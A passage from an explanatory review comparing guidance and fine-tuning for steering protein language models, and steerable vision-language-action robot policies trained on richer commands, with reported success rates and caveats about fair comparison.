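One of their tests used PbrR, a protein that can be used to detect lead in water. Variants that bind lead more strongly usually also bind more zinc, which causes false alarms. The researchers had measurements for 1,098 variants and wanted new ones that improved on the best known combinations of high lead binding and low zinc binding. They trained one predictor for each metal and used both to guide ESM C, a protein language model.

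| Method | Sequences predicted to meet both goals |
|---|---|
| Generate 1,000, keep the best 100 | 16% |
| Guidance | 75% |

The fine-tuned model stayed close to the best variants in its training data and failed to reach the target region. Xiong and colleagues then set three other combinations of lead and zinc binding as targets. Guidance met them 85 per cent of the time on average, without new training. Fine-tuning would have needed new data and another training run for each.

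On three other proteins, with 2,000 labelled sequences each, guidance again had the highest success rate, while fine-tuning mostly produced sequences very close to its training examples. When the goal was to make eight small proteins more stable, fine-tuning helped with only some of them.

This comparison is fairer than the one by Yang and colleagues, but it still gave guidance an advantage, because the predictors learned from both good and bad variants while fine-tuning used only the best ones. Dong and colleagues avoided this limitation in SteerLM by fine-tuning on every answer together with its ratings. A protein model fine-tuned on sequences with their measured fitness, or trained by preference optimisation, might do much better than the one in these tests. Here too, predictors scored the results.

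Xiong and colleagues also tested guidance in the laboratory, on an enzyme that edits DNA by changing the letter A to G. They first generated 2,000 variants without guidance, measured them in bacteria and trained a classifier on the results. Then they generated 2,000 more with guidance. Average activity, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no enrichment, rose from −0.28 to 0.66. The best variant was more active than an editor produced by seven rounds of directed evolution, in which researchers mutate a protein, select the best version and repeat. The model that generated this variant was trained on data containing no engineered editors of this type, so it could not have copied one.

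The laboratory result removes the doubt about predictors for this enzyme and confirms that guidance can work. It does not show that guidance works better than fine-tuning, because the experiment did not include a fine-tuned model.

### Richer commands for robots

Robot controllers pose a different problem because, while learning to complete tasks, they learn many small skills that their training data doesn't name. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a text command and outputs movements. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a model of images and text on recordings of robots, each labelled with a short description of the whole task, such as "put the carrot in the pot".

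Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, kept the recordings and rewrote the commands. Other AI models located the objects, tracked the robot's gripper and split each recording into stages. Google's Gemini then described each stage in several ways:

- as a subtask, such as reaching for the carrot
- as a movement, such as moving left and closing the gripper
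- as a path for the gripper, given in image coordinates
- as a point in the image where the robot should grasp or release something
- as a mixture of these.

This turned about 38,000 task descriptions into nearly 2 million commands. During training, the researchers replaced the usual description with a randomly chosen command that applied at that point in the task.

A person first gave the commands, at most one every two seconds. When the person could use every style of command, the robot succeeded at nearly every task. Each style alone also did better than ordinary task descriptions, though the best one depended on the task. Pointing worked well for objects whose names the robot had never learned, and movement commands were best for spatial tasks.

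In the next experiment, a second model read the task, reasoned about it in writing and chose the commands. These are the success rates over 12 groups of tasks on a real robot arm, with standard errors between 3 and 5 percentage points:

| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA, ordinary commands | 50.5% |
| π0.5, ordinary commands | 61.3% |
| One model that reasons before it moves (ECoT) | 77.5% |
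| Steerable model, second model does not reason | 66.7% |
| Steerable OpenVLA, second model reasons | 84.6% |
| Steerable π0.5, second model reasons | 83.7% |

The rise from 50.5 to 84.6 per cent overstates the effect of the new commands, because the steerable system also had a second model and written reasoning. Its lead over ECoT, which also uses written reasoning, is about 7 points and could be due to chance.

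Another experiment better isolates the effect of the commands. Gemini 3.0 directed the robot through longer tasks, and the robot completed 64 per cent of the steps when Gemini could give only subtasks, compared with 84 per cent when it had a wider choice of commands. In one case the robot kept reaching for a vegetable when told to get a hammer. Repeating the instruction would not have helped, but Gemini could tell the arm to move up and to the right.

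Control over movement was still imprecise. When told to move left, the robot usually headed for an object on the left that it could pick up. This made short commands surprisingly useful, but the robot might choose the wrong object if there were several on that side.

The steerable models fall somewhere between built-in control and control added afterwards. OpenVLA was trained on the richer commands from the start of its robot training, but its underlying model of images and text had already been trained. π0.5 had already learned to control robots before the researchers fine-tuned it on the new commands. The two versions did about equally well, which suggests that the commands do not have to be included from the start. However, the models differ in too many ways for this comparison to be a test of timing.

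Researchers can also steer a finished robot model while it runs, for example by sampling several movements and choosing the one that another network rates highest. Chen and colleagues discuss these methods but did not compare them with their own, so their study shows that better training commands help, but not whether run-time steering would have done worse.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the difference comes from how many labeled examples are available. Image models learn from collections in which every picture has a class or a caption, so developers can build in control during training with little extra work. A protein developer with 200 measurements could tag only a tiny share of the pretraining sequences, too few for a model to learn what the tag means. Those measurements can still train a small predictor, which is why guidance suits this case.

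Labels can be easier to obtain for robot actions than for proteins. The robot researchers increased their number of labels about fiftyfold without recording any new movements, because another model could identify the robot's actions from video. Nobody can determine a protein's brightness from its sequence in the same way. Stocco and colleagues consider the lack of reliable scores for properties such as catalytic activity a major obstacle, and it affects both guidance and reward training.

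The answer also depends on whether developers know in advance what people will want to control. In the PbrR test, the targets changed after training, and guidance could steer toward the new ones immediately. Developers can also train the model on a general vocabulary, as with the robot commands. No list of object names covers everything on a kitchen table, but "grasp the object at this point" works even for an object nobody had thought of. Mancelle's 844 units serve a similar purpose for text.

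Both approaches rely on what the model has already learned to produce. The robot could grasp unfamiliar objects before it could be told to, and some of ESM C's unguided sequences already fell in the target region. Guidance made such outputs more common. For outputs that a model almost never produces, Stocco and colleagues consider changing the weights more flexible if good data are available. The fine-tuned PbrR model shows how much the data matter, since training on the best known variants mostly produced similar ones. For targets far outside what the base model produces, Xiong and colleagues suggest combining guidance with methods that retrain the model to increase a reward.
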